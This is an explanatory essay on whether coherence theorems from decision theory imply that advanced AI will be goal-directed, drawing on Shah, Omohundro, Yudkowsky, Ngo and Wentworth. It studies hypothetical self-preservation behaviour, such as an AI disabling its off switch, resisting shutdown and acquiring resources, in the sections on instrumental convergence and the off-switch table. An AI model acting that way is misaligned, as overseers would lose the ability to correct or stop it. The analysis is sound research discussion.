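# Two readings of the claim that AI will be goal-directed: the trivial one and the substantive one

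## What does it mean to say that AI will be goal-directed, and why do risk arguments need it?

In writing on AI risk, a goal-directed system steers the world toward particular outcomes, over long periods and despite obstacles. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes this behavior as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". A person saving for a house behaves this way for years. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect future systems to behave this way too, more skillfully than any human, and much of their argument that AI is dangerous depends on that expectation.

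One well-known argument that AI will be goal-directed comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. On this argument, a sufficiently capable system will act as if it maximizes a utility function, and will therefore pursue long-range goals in the world. But the claim about utility functions can be true of anything, even a robot that twitches at random, while the claim about long-range goals is a prediction that could turn out false. Explaining how an argument might move from the first claim to the second requires a few terms.

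### Policies, outcomes and utilities

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to an office across a courtyard by ten. The robot's history at any moment is everything it has observed and done so far, down to each camera frame and turn of the wheels. Its policy is the rule that gives its next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, for every history it could face, including the many it never will. One line of that policy might be "If the rain sensor reads wet, take the corridor." A complete history runs from the robot's first moment of operation to its last. A state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, for example with the parcel on the desk, the robot in the hall and the clock at 9:58. It holds no record of the route unless the robot keeps a log or has left traces, such as wet tracks on the carpet.

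A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Someone has to specify what counts as an outcome, and that choice can affect the numbers. Suppose one robot rolls straight to the desk, while another drives forty laps of the car park, recharges, and still arrives by ten. If outcomes are states at ten o'clock, and both mornings end in the same state, they get the same number. If outcomes are complete histories, the numbers can differ, and the definition allows the forty laps to score higher.

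Suppose the robot can deliver the parcel on time, late, or never. We assign "on time" a utility of 1 and "never" a utility of 0. To find the utility of "late", decision theorists use a lottery, which is an option that yields various outcomes with given probabilities. They look for the lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers exactly as good as the middle one, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. If the robot is indifferent between a guaranteed late delivery and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of "on time" and a 1/4 chance of "never", then "late" has a utility of 3/4.

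Now the robot has to pick a route. The corridor is dry but slow, so the parcel will certainly be late. The courtyard gives an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of the puddle. To get the expected utility of a route, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

- Corridor: 1 × 0.75 = 0.75
- Courtyard: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.80

An expected utility maximizer takes the courtyard on the dry day, but takes the corridor if rain lowers the chance of success in the courtyard to 70%. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change these choices. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives the outcomes utilities of 5, 4 and 1, and on the dry day the courtyard still has the higher expected utility, 4.2 against 4 for the corridor.

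This robot came with its numbers supplied. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked from the other end. They began with bare preferences between lotteries and asked when a utility function exists that fits them. Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
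- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers any given chance of A to the same chance of B, when whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Such an agent is called coherent.

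People often fall short of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an example in a talk at Stanford, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* abridges. Most people would choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one preceded by a coin flip that pays nothing on tails, whichever option they chose. Anyone who makes both majority choices violates independence, and no utility function fits their choices.

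The theorem establishes that a fitting utility function exists, but not that the agent has such a function inside it or ever calculates with one. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates this with a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, his spending will look as though he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. An outsider could afterwards describe his choices equally well with a price of $510,000 or $590,000, whether or not he had any price in mind.

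### Why a goal can lead to a fight over the off switch

The danger comes from a different idea, instrumental convergence, which is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, pairs it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent system will have decent goals just because it is intelligent.

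The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already laid out the reasoning about means in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Anything an agent does, whether it computes or builds, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He concluded that for almost any goal, more of these resources let the agent do better. He listed four resulting "drives": toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. His favourite example was a chess machine. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so if it cares about winning games and understands its situation, it has reason to prevent that, even if its programmer never thought about self-preservation. Omohundro allowed that an agent may not follow a drive if its goals explicitly reward it for not doing so.

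The same reasoning applies to errands. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee, which gives it a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. The delivery robot is in the same position because it delivers nothing while it is off, and it would deliver more parcels on time if it had a spare battery and a key to every door. An ordinary delivery robot will not act on these incentives because it has no information about off switches. The worry concerns systems that have extensive knowledge of the world and can act on it.

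Such a system need not have a malicious goal to be dangerous. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky imagined a robot ordered to fill a cauldron, with a utility function of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This modest-sounding goal has two problems. First, it leaves out other things the people who wrote it care about, such as not flooding the workshop or killing bystanders. That omission is harmless when the robot has only a couple of options, but not when it has thousands. Second, the robot never quite finishes the task, because it can always make it very slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. A powerful enough robot would keep pouring, or build other robots to keep the cauldron full in case something happened to it.

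The claim that an AI system would resist shutdown and gather resources on its own depends on the system having a goal, some outcome to protect. Harm from misuse or malfunction doesn't require a goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has offered Google Maps as a contrast, since it searches for good routes but doesn't try to acquire more computers to run on. An argument that advanced AI will be dangerous in this way therefore has to show or assume that it will be goal-directed.

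### The short argument

Omohundro linked the two bodies of ideas in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He argued that self-improvement leads AI systems of any design toward the rational agent of von Neumann's economics, and that such agents exhibit the four drives. He repeated the case at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Yudkowsky developed the link between competence and coherence in essays of the 2010s, including Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, and in the Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem* (May 2016). In 2018 Shah objected that coherence theorems cannot show that an AI system will have goals.

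Shah later set down the kind of argument he had in mind, one he says he used to hear fairly often. It has four steps:

1. Suppose that superintelligent agents will exist.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, so it will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. An observer can therefore model it as an expected utility maximizer.
4. Therefore it will pursue resources and self-preservation, with fatal results for humanity.

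Each step after the supposition has credible support. Coherence arguments support the second step by holding that an incoherent agent loses things it values. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a lecture transcript, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and never end up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, though how far this pressure pushes an agent toward all four axioms is disputed. The third step is the theorem, and the fourth looks like an application of instrumental convergence.

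### Where the meaning would have to change

Equivocation is the use of one expression in two senses within a single argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not. Suppose a woman gives up her Saturday to help a friend move house, and somebody remarks that she must have wanted to, since nobody forced her. He adds that people who only ever do what they want are selfish, and that everyone always does what they want, so even she is selfish. In the remark about her Saturday, "wanted to" means only that she chose to help, but in the remark about selfish people, "what they want" means their own comfort ahead of anyone else's. Each remark sounds true in its own sense, but if "want" has the same sense throughout, one of them is plainly false.

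The four-step argument depends on the phrase "maximizes a utility function", which has a trivial reading and a substantive one. The theorem behind step three puts no limit on what the function rewards. If outcomes are complete histories, the function can give the top score to one exact sequence of twitches and zero to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. On the trivial reading, therefore, a system maximizes some utility function whatever it does. Step four requires a much narrower utility function, one that scores how the world turns out over a long period, so that more resources and continued operation bring a higher score. This is the substantive reading, and a system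 that fits it is goal-directed.

Applied to the delivery robot, the two readings come apart as follows.

| | Trivial reading | Substantive reading |
|---|---|---|
| What it claims | Some utility function, with no limit on its form, gives the robot's behaviour the highest score | The robot steers the world toward particular outcomes, over long periods and past obstacles |
| Somebody locks the courtyard door | No prediction: the robot may find another way, stop, or spin on the spot | The robot looks for another way to the office |
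| Somebody reaches for the off switch | No prediction | The robot has reason to prevent it, if it understands what the switch does and staying on serves its goal |
| Behaviour that would count against it | None | Giving up at the locked door when the robot knows another one is open |

A robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator meets every condition in the trivial column, but it does not resist being unplugged. So on the trivial reading, step three holds but step four does not follow from it. On the substantive reading, step four is fairly plausible, but step three no longer follows from the theorem. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, condenses his objection to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not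 make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts this logic but contends that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah agrees that the argument works with an extra premise, that the system cares about things and that those things are fairly simple, unlike an exact list of twitches. In his view, adding this premise amounts to assuming goal-directedness and then working out what follows. He also thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he disputes the claim that the mathematics of rational choice is enough to establish this.

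## Can any behaviour be described as maximizing a utility function?

Any behaviour can be described as maximizing a utility function if nothing limits what the function may reward. A short proof gives every complete history the same utility, say 0. Every policy then has an expected utility of 0, so every system maximizes this function, even one that does nothing. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward function plays the same role. It assigns a number to each step, and the system's score is the total. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function trivial if all policies get the same expected total under it.

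A constant utility function fits every behaviour equally well, so it is a poor description of any particular one. Shah's 2018 post gives a utility function that fits one particular policy.

### A utility function built from the policy

Take any policy that names one action for every history. For a history h and a possible next action a, Shah defined:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

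The agent's utility is the sum of this number over all steps. Suppose a robot arm can twitch left (L) or right (R) and runs for three steps. If we ignore its observations, it can face seven histories: the empty one at the start, two after one twitch, and four after two. A coin toss for each history determines which way the arm's policy tells it to twitch.

| History so far | Next action |
|---|---|
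| none | L |
| L | R |
| R | R |
| L, L | L |
| L, R | R |
| R, L | L |
| R, R | L |

An arm that follows this policy twitches L, R, R and scores 3. An arm that twitches left every time scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, because its second twitch differs from the table but its third matches the entry for two lefts. An arm that twitches right every time scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Each step scores at most 1, so the maximum is 3, and only L, R, R reaches it.

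The same reasoning applies to any such policy and any fixed number of steps. With n steps, the highest possible total is n, and an agent following the policy always gets n, however the world responds, because it takes the prescribed action at every step. The policy therefore maximizes expected utility under any beliefs about the world. Any policy that departs from it in a situation that has some chance of arising has lower expected utility.

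One reader of Shah's post had earlier called this the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Nobody can write down the function without already knowing the policy, so it doesn't help predict the policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result that also covers policies with some randomness. Their reward is 0 for any action the policy might take and −1 for any other, so the policy always gets a total of 0, which is the maximum. If the policy takes one definite action in each state, no other policy does as well. But if it might take any action in any state, like a robot whose motors run on random numbers, no action is penalized and the function is constant again. The robot then maximizes a utility function that every other robot also maximizes.

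The proof uses policies and rewards that don't depend on anything before the current state, so the construction doesn't require a long memory. But the reward must depend on the action itself, so a utility function over states alone won't work unless the state includes a record of the action.

### What if the agent can end the episode?

Shah noted that this construction had appeared in earlier work, including *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which is about training AI systems with a reward function learned from human feedback. One of the paper's authors pointed out in a comment on Shah's post that Shah's version can fail when the agent's actions affect how long it keeps running.

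Suppose the policy tells a robot to press its own off switch at the first step. The policy also has entries for later steps, since it covers every history the robot could face, including those in which it failed to press the switch. Compare a robot that obeys with one that ignores the switch and then follows the policy for five more steps:

| | Presses the switch | Ignores the switch, then obeys |
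|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps 2 to 6 | nothing, because the robot is off | 1 each |
| Total | 1 | 5 |
| Total with the repair | 1 | 0 |

In the unrepaired version, the policy gets a utility of 1 and an alternative gets 5, under the function meant to make the policy optimal. Keeping utility at 0 on every step after the first deviation fixes this. An agent that deviates then gives up the 1 it could have had at that step and all utility afterwards, so deviating never increases its total utility.

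Leike and colleagues wanted to show that a reward function for good behaviour exists. They let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history was in H. They added that a learned reward model might still lack the capacity to represent that function, or might need too much data to learn it. But the proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being good. If H contains exactly the histories that some aimless policy can produce, the same rule makes that policy optimal.

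Shah accepted the correction and said he had been assuming an agent that runs forever, for which either version works, provided that later steps count for less so that the total stays finite. The penalties that Skalse and colleagues use avoid the problem without a special rule. Ignoring the switch carries a penalty of 1, which no later obedience can offset, and pressing it carries none.

### The twitching robot and other agents without goals

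Shah applied his construction to agents that few people would call goal-directed: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks option "A", and an agent that follows a random policy, like the coin-toss table above. All three maximize some utility function, and Shah saw no particular way to exploit any of them.

In a coherence argument, exploiting an agent means leading it into a loss by its own standards. Anybody can take the twitching robot's battery, but this doesn't exploit the robot, because it had no preference about its battery. The second agent will sign away its house if signing is option "A", but this doesn't exploit it either, because signing gets the highest possible score under the utility function that fits it. Shah found it hard to see such agents as having preferences at all, in the ordinary sense, so he thought it made little sense to talk of exploiting them.

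Even travelling in circles need not be a loss. Omohundro's traveller keeps driving from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back to Memphis, which wastes fuel if the outcomes are cities. But if the outcomes are complete histories, a utility function can favour being in Chicago in the first hour, New York in the second and Memphis in the third, which makes the round trip worth the fuel. A reviewer of Shah's post suggested that coherence must at least rule out giving away unlimited money for nothing. Shah replied that no theorem rules this out, since the giver might value the recipient's happiness or trust the recipient to use the money better.

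Another reader worried that a twitching robot might be dangerous, because a robot that maximizes its twitches has reason to guard against breakdowns that would stop it twitching. Some utility functions that reward twitching would give it this reason, but others would not. Suppose a twitch is worth 1 now, 1/3 at the next step, 1/9 at the step after that, and so on. All the later twitches together are worth 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, which is less than the value of twitching now. The robot would therefore always lose more utility than it gained by skipping a twitch to protect itself. Shah noted that if a robot whose motors run on random numbers breaks down, an observer can fit a utility function that rewards breaking down at that exact moment.

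A more natural objection is that none of these agents is intelligent, and the worry is about superintelligence. Shah answered that an agent could contain a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of everything it might do, yet act without using it at all. He agreed that nobody would build such an agent, and a full table of random actions for a long-lived agent wouldn't fit in the universe. But an argument that relies on what people would build, or on what physics allows, no longer rests on the mathematics of choice alone. Shah also expected that a system with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

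### What the theorem still does

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem remains true when outcomes are complete histories, and Shah suggested viewing it as a way to compress a description of choices. Suppose an agent may have to choose between any two of 1,000 outcomes. A complete record of its choices has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 1,000 outcomes holds the same information. Including lotteries would make the record infinitely long, because there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to 1,000 outcomes. But if the agent satisfies the axioms, 1,000 numbers are enough, one utility for each outcome. They can be used to calculate the expected utilities of any two lotteries, and the agent picks the lottery with the higher one.

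If outcomes are complete histories, the list of utilities gets very long. A robot arm that twitches left or right a hundred times has more than 10³⁰ possible sequences. A record of the agent's choices between lotteries would be even longer, so the list still compresses them. But the axioms allow each outcome to have any utility, regardless of the others. They govern how the agent weighs chances of outcomes against each other, while the fear about AI is about which outcomes it ranks highly.

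Shah illustrated this by imagining a deterministic universe and an AI system that can predict it perfectly. If the argument for AI risk is sound, it should apply there too. But such a system doesn't need probabilities, so the axioms about lotteries don't constrain it, and the theorem requires little more than transitivity. Shah doubted that anyone could derive a catastrophe from that requirement. And if an observer sees only the one history that the system brings about, even transitivity is satisfied automatically, because a ranking with that history at the top always fits.

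### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers noticed the difficulty more than twenty years before Shah's post, while arguing about what counts as the same outcome. John Broome invented their standard example, a man called Maurice, in the early 1990s, and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses it. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

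Maurice's preferences are circular, but his explanation for them is reasonable. One response is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Staying home is cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, he has an ordinary ranking, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

Broome saw that this defence can excuse anyone's preferences unless there is some limit on splitting outcomes. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Because of odd feelings about each pairing, Herb picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat. If he treats "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, his preferences become transitive. The same move removes any circle of preferences.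 Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, follows Broome in calling this the "emptiness problem".

James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) comes closest to Shah's argument. Dreier wrote that fine individuation "threatens to trivialize the axioms", and argued that nobody could ever reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. She makes these choices at different times and in different circumstances, so the Y she turned down first is not quite the Y she chose second. Dreier also thought it misleading to treat decision theory as advice to maximize expected utility, because people who break the axioms have no utility function to maximize and people who obey them already maximize theirs. When Shah later read the paper, he said it had basically all of the technical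 content of his post.

Several philosophers have tried to limit the splitting. Broome allowed two outcomes to count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, so somebody has to judge which preferences are reasonable. Dreier's test is to ask Maurice whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home as someone who had been offered only Rome, a choice he could never face. If he would rather stay at home, he really does care about what he is turning down, and his circle of preferences is not irrational. Mamou objects that the test wrongly fails some people. His example, Mauricette, has the same circle of preferences because Rome makes her homesick, but only when she could have stayed at home. She would rather go mountaineering than stay at home whatever else had been on offer, so she fails the test, although her preferences seem as sensible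 as Maurice's. Filipović concludes that every such limit is either too permissive or unjustified, and proposes giving up fine individuation and accepting that transitivity is not a universal requirement of rationality.

Applying these limits to an AI system would require knowledge that the short argument for AI risk doesn't provide. Dreier's test depends on what Maurice would say about an impossible choice, and Broome's depends on a view about which preferences make sense. The short argument starts only from the assumption that the system is superintelligent.

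### When choices can conflict

All of these rescues depend on redefining the outcomes. If the outcomes stay fixed, agents can violate the axioms, as in Yudkowsky's example of the two money gambles. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of x, and $5 million a utility of 1. Choosing a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million requires x to be greater than 0.9. Choosing a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million requires 0.45 to be greater than 0.5x, so x would also have to be less than 0.9, which is impossible.

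Someone could defend these choices by treating $0 as two different outcomes. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million might hurt more than ordinary bad luck, so suppose it has a utility of −2 instead of 0. If x is 0.8, the 90% gamble is worth (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 2) = 0.7, which is less than the certain million. The second comparison is 0.45 against 0.40, which also matches the choice made. The two choices are therefore inconsistent only if money is all that counts.

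One critic of Shah's post replied by appealing to counterfactual behaviour, meaning what a system would have done in other circumstances. People can often establish this quite well, for instance by rerunning a program with different inputs. If they know how a system behaves across many situations, and measure that behaviour in terms of something ordinary such as food or energy, its choices can contradict each other, so the claim that it maximizes expected utility could be false. The critic expected coherence theorems to yield real predictions even about an E. coli bacterium swimming in search of food.

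Counterfactual behaviour is not enough on its own. A policy already specifies what to do after histories that never happen, and Shah's function still fits it, because the function treats every action after every history as a separate outcome. Two choices can conflict only if somebody decides that they concern the same outcomes.

Shah agreed with this reply that the claim has content once someone knows the system's counterfactual behaviour, and that it is often obvious what to count as a limited resource for a particular system. He said he might change his title to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk", which he thought would leave the post essentially the same. But the argument he was attacking is about a future system, and all we know about that system is that it is intelligent. He asked how anyone could work out its counterfactual behaviour from that.

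## Does the claim gain content if the system must care about states of the world?

Shah's function rewards actions regardless of their effect on the world. The most natural fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, so that a twitch adds no utility unless it changes that state. One reader of Shah's post thought people had always meant this, because the examples in Yudkowsky's essay on coherent decisions are about states.

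### A round trip for $150

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) examined the requirement that the system care about states of the world. He used the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, though the traveller could have stayed at each stop for free.

If only the city and the money matter, and every dollar counts the same, the three payments contradict each other. Let v(F), v(J) and v(B) be what it is worth to the traveller, in dollars, to be in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. Each payment reveals a strict preference for moving on:

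- v(J) − 50 > v(F)
- v(B) − 50 > v(J)
- v(F) − 50 > v(B)

When we add the three lines, each city's value appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves −150 > 0, which is false, so no values for the cities can satisfy all three lines.

Even this contradiction depends on an assumption about money. A traveller who sets out with $1,000 comes home with $850, which is a different state, so someone who preferred having less money could make all three payments with transitive preferences. Ngo noted that the money stands for anything the agent values, so the example assumes that the traveller would rather keep it.

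If the whole trip matters, the contradiction disappears, as it did for Omohundro's traveller. Suppose the traveller values a completed circle at $200 and otherwise cares only about the fares.

| Complete history | Value of the trip | Fares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in San Francisco | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop in San Jose | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Stop in Berkeley | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Go all the way round | 200 | 150 | 50 |

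At every stop, carrying on leads to a total of 50 and giving up leads to less, so the traveller pays each fare and makes no mistake.

### Coherent behaviour over time

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single moment, between outcomes of which only one will happen. The axioms allow those preferences to change afterwards. For example, somebody who has just won $1 million will probably care less about other prizes. But the claim that a highly capable AI system will look coherent is about its behaviour over a long time. Ngo therefore offered two definitions of coherent behaviour over time, one using states and the other using complete histories.

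On the state definition, behaviour is coherent if some fixed assignment of values to states explains every choice. A state can matter for its own sake and for what it leads to, so its total value V has two parts:

V(s) = R(s) + max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R(s) is the value of state s in itself, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum is therefore the expected value of taking action a, and "max" selects the available action with the highest expected value. A state's total value is its own value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. This is a Bellman equation. The agent counts as coherent if there is some R for which it always takes the best action.

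Suppose the traveller has free tickets and three evenings. An evening is worth 1 in San Francisco, 0 in San Jose and 5 in Berkeley, and between evenings the traveller can stay or take the next leg of the circle. From the second evening on, being in San Jose is worth 0 + 5 = 5, because Berkeley is one leg away. Being in San Francisco is worth only 1 + 1 = 2, because Berkeley is out of reach. On the first evening, San Francisco is therefore worth 1 + 5 = 6, and the best move is to leave for San Jose, even though an evening there is worth 0.

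The equation doesn't depend on how the agent reached its current state. *MDPs and the Bellman Equation Intuitively Explained* illustrates this assumption with a taxi driver who has just arrived in San Francisco. Whether the driver came from Berkeley or San Jose may have affected their mood, but it doesn't affect the profit on future trips.

Someone who keeps circling between cities at $50 a leg does not meet the state definition, because they eventually reach whichever city they value most and then pay to leave it.

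If outcomes are defined as complete histories, no observed behaviour can be incoherent, because some utility function always ranks the history that happened highest. Yudkowsky treats paying to end up back where you started as a clear example of incoherence, so Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky can't have had complete histories in mind. The claim about AI would then have to be about preferences over states of the world.

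### What goes wrong with states

No theorem requires preferences to be about states, and Ngo argued that many ordinary ones aren't. For example, an author might want at least one person to read a book in every year of the coming millennium. No snapshot of the world shows whether the author has succeeded, because by the year 3000 the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo another example, a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

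Adding up values over time doesn't capture the author's goal. Suppose the last snapshot of each year did reliably show whether anyone had read the book that year, and each year with a reader earned one point. A guarantee of readers in exactly 999 of the thousand years would score 999 points. A 99% chance of readers in all thousand years, and otherwise none at all, would score an average of 990. The guarantee scores higher, but the author would take the gamble, because the goal is an unbroken run and the guarantee rules that out.

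Moral rules don't fit into a single snapshot of the world either. A person who refuses to lie cares about what they do along the way as well as how things end up, and Ngo thought almost everybody reasons like this some of the time. A limit on the time and resources an AI service may use has the same problem.

A physicist might answer that the present state of the universe contains information about its whole past, since the laws of physics seem to be reversible. Ngo replied that if we count that information, preferences over states have all the problems of preferences over histories. A function of the final state could then reward any sequence of twitches by rewarding the exact arrangement of particles that the sequence leaves behind.

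No theorem requires an agent's utility function to stay the same, either. If the traveller's tastes change between legs, the three inequalities describe three different sets of values, and adding them together proves nothing. Ngo gave this objection little weight. The better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it loses if its wants change, so he accepted that a very intelligent system would probably keep its utility function stable. One reader added that an agent that foresees a change in its goals could bargain with its future self and pursue a mixture of its current and future goals.

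He also pointed out that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco a little older and with new memories. If we call this later state F′, the last inequality becomes v(F′) − 50 > v(B), and the three inequalities now add up to v(F′) > v(F) + 150. That preference is odd but not contradictory. Every choice an agent makes is between states it has never been offered before, so no series of choices can prove that its preferences over states conflict.

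No axiom stops an agent from caring enormously about details of a state that people ignore in daily life. If a friend refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say that they changed their mind, although accepting the second offer leads to a different state from accepting the first, because they now have an ice cream and remember refusing one. We also treat two outcomes as the same if they differ only in the pattern of static on a television. Preferences over states are therefore as open as preferences over histories to the emptiness problem that Broome found in Maurice's holidays.

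Ngo later added a difficulty about beliefs. An agent in the real world can only do what it believes is best, and an observer who has seen a limited number of its actions can always find some beliefs that justify them. For example, the traveller may believe that anyone who completes the circle wins a prize. We could require the beliefs to be reasonable, but there is no agreed account of which beliefs are reasonable.

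The claim therefore has content only if someone sorts outcomes by the features that people consider important and makes an exception for goals that extend over time. Ngo argued that the standard coherence arguments no longer apply once this is done. He thought it better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

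In a note now at the top of his post, he says he is no longer confident that the two definitions are useful, though he still broadly stands by the post. In 2024 he mentored a project, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, that measures a policy's coherence by how likely the policy is to have come from a randomly chosen reward function. His doubts about the definitions barely weaken his objections, because the thousand-year book and the sunburned traveller are problems for any definition that uses states.

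### A theorem about final states

If somebody does decide what the utility function may depend on, a coherence theorem can have real content. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved one for a deliberately simple world with three features:

- The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, so nothing is left to chance.
- The agent sees the entire state, and its policy depends only on that state and the time.
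- Only the final state has any value. Nothing that happens on the way counts.

They proved that some policies in such a world are optimal only if all the final states have the same value.

The paper's simplest example is an agent that can reach any state at every step but always stays where it is. A robot in room 1 of a ten-room building, for instance, could go to any other room but doesn't, so if its policy is optimal, room 1 must be at least as good as all the others. The same is true of every other room, so all ten must be equally good, and the robot can't be trying to end up in any particular one.

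The general proof works backwards from the end, as the traveller did with three evenings, except that no state before the last has any value of its own:

V(s, t) = max over reachable s′ of V(s′, t + 1)

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* illustrated the main step with a building that has a front door, a side door and two prize rooms, A and B, which can both be reached from either door. Suppose a policy goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies that A is worth at least as much as B, and the second implies that B is worth at least as much as A, so the two rooms must be worth the same.

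If the conflict comes earlier, between two intermediate states, those states must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z, so these equalities can connect more than two final states. If they connect every final state, the value function must be constant. Wentworth and Lorell show that otherwise the policy is optimal for some value function that isn't constant.

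The theorem applies to Ngo's traveller if we ignore the fares and suppose that the traveller's policy is always to take the next leg. At the last step, the traveller would go from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, or from Berkeley to San Francisco, although staying is possible in each case. The three cities must therefore be equally good places to finish. To establish this, we need to know what the traveller would do at the last step in each city. One observed trip isn't enough, because a traveller who finishes in San Francisco may have wanted to end there.

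Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), a forerunner of the theorem, derives the same result for an agent with circular choices among a cookie, a pizza and a carrot. It also suggests excluding the constant utility function by requiring an agent to choose at random between options of equal value. If the agent then makes the same circular choices every time, the three foods can't have equal value, and no other values fit those choices.

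### How much does the theorem rule out?

Requiring the system to care about states of the world rules out less than the ten-room example may suggest. If the robot leaves room 10 for room 1 but still stays put in the other nine, its policy is optimal when rooms 1 to 9 are worth 1 and room 10 is worth 0. This utility function over final states isn't constant, but we have learned only that the robot avoids one room. Wentworth observed in the earlier post that a circle of choices only makes the value function "a little more trivial", unless there are enough circles to connect everything.

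The theorem depends on the condition that nothing along the way is rewarded. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if each step can carry its own reward, any policy is optimal for some rewards, just as with Shah's function. In their view, this bears on the objection that everything maximizes some utility function, because coherence has always been about utility over something specific, and it has content when an agent acts now to influence a state far in the future. An agent that isn't coherent in this sense can still maximize a utility function, but mostly one about immediate things. Wentworth later said that the theorem also extends to worlds with occasional rewards along the way, provided there are long stretches without any.

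Some of the simplifications matter more than others. The paper predicts that the result will hold approximately for nearly optimal policies. For those policies, a conflict between two choices would show that the options are close in value, not equal. But the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state, and no real system can. Such an agent might also use the world to store information for later, which the theorem doesn't cover.

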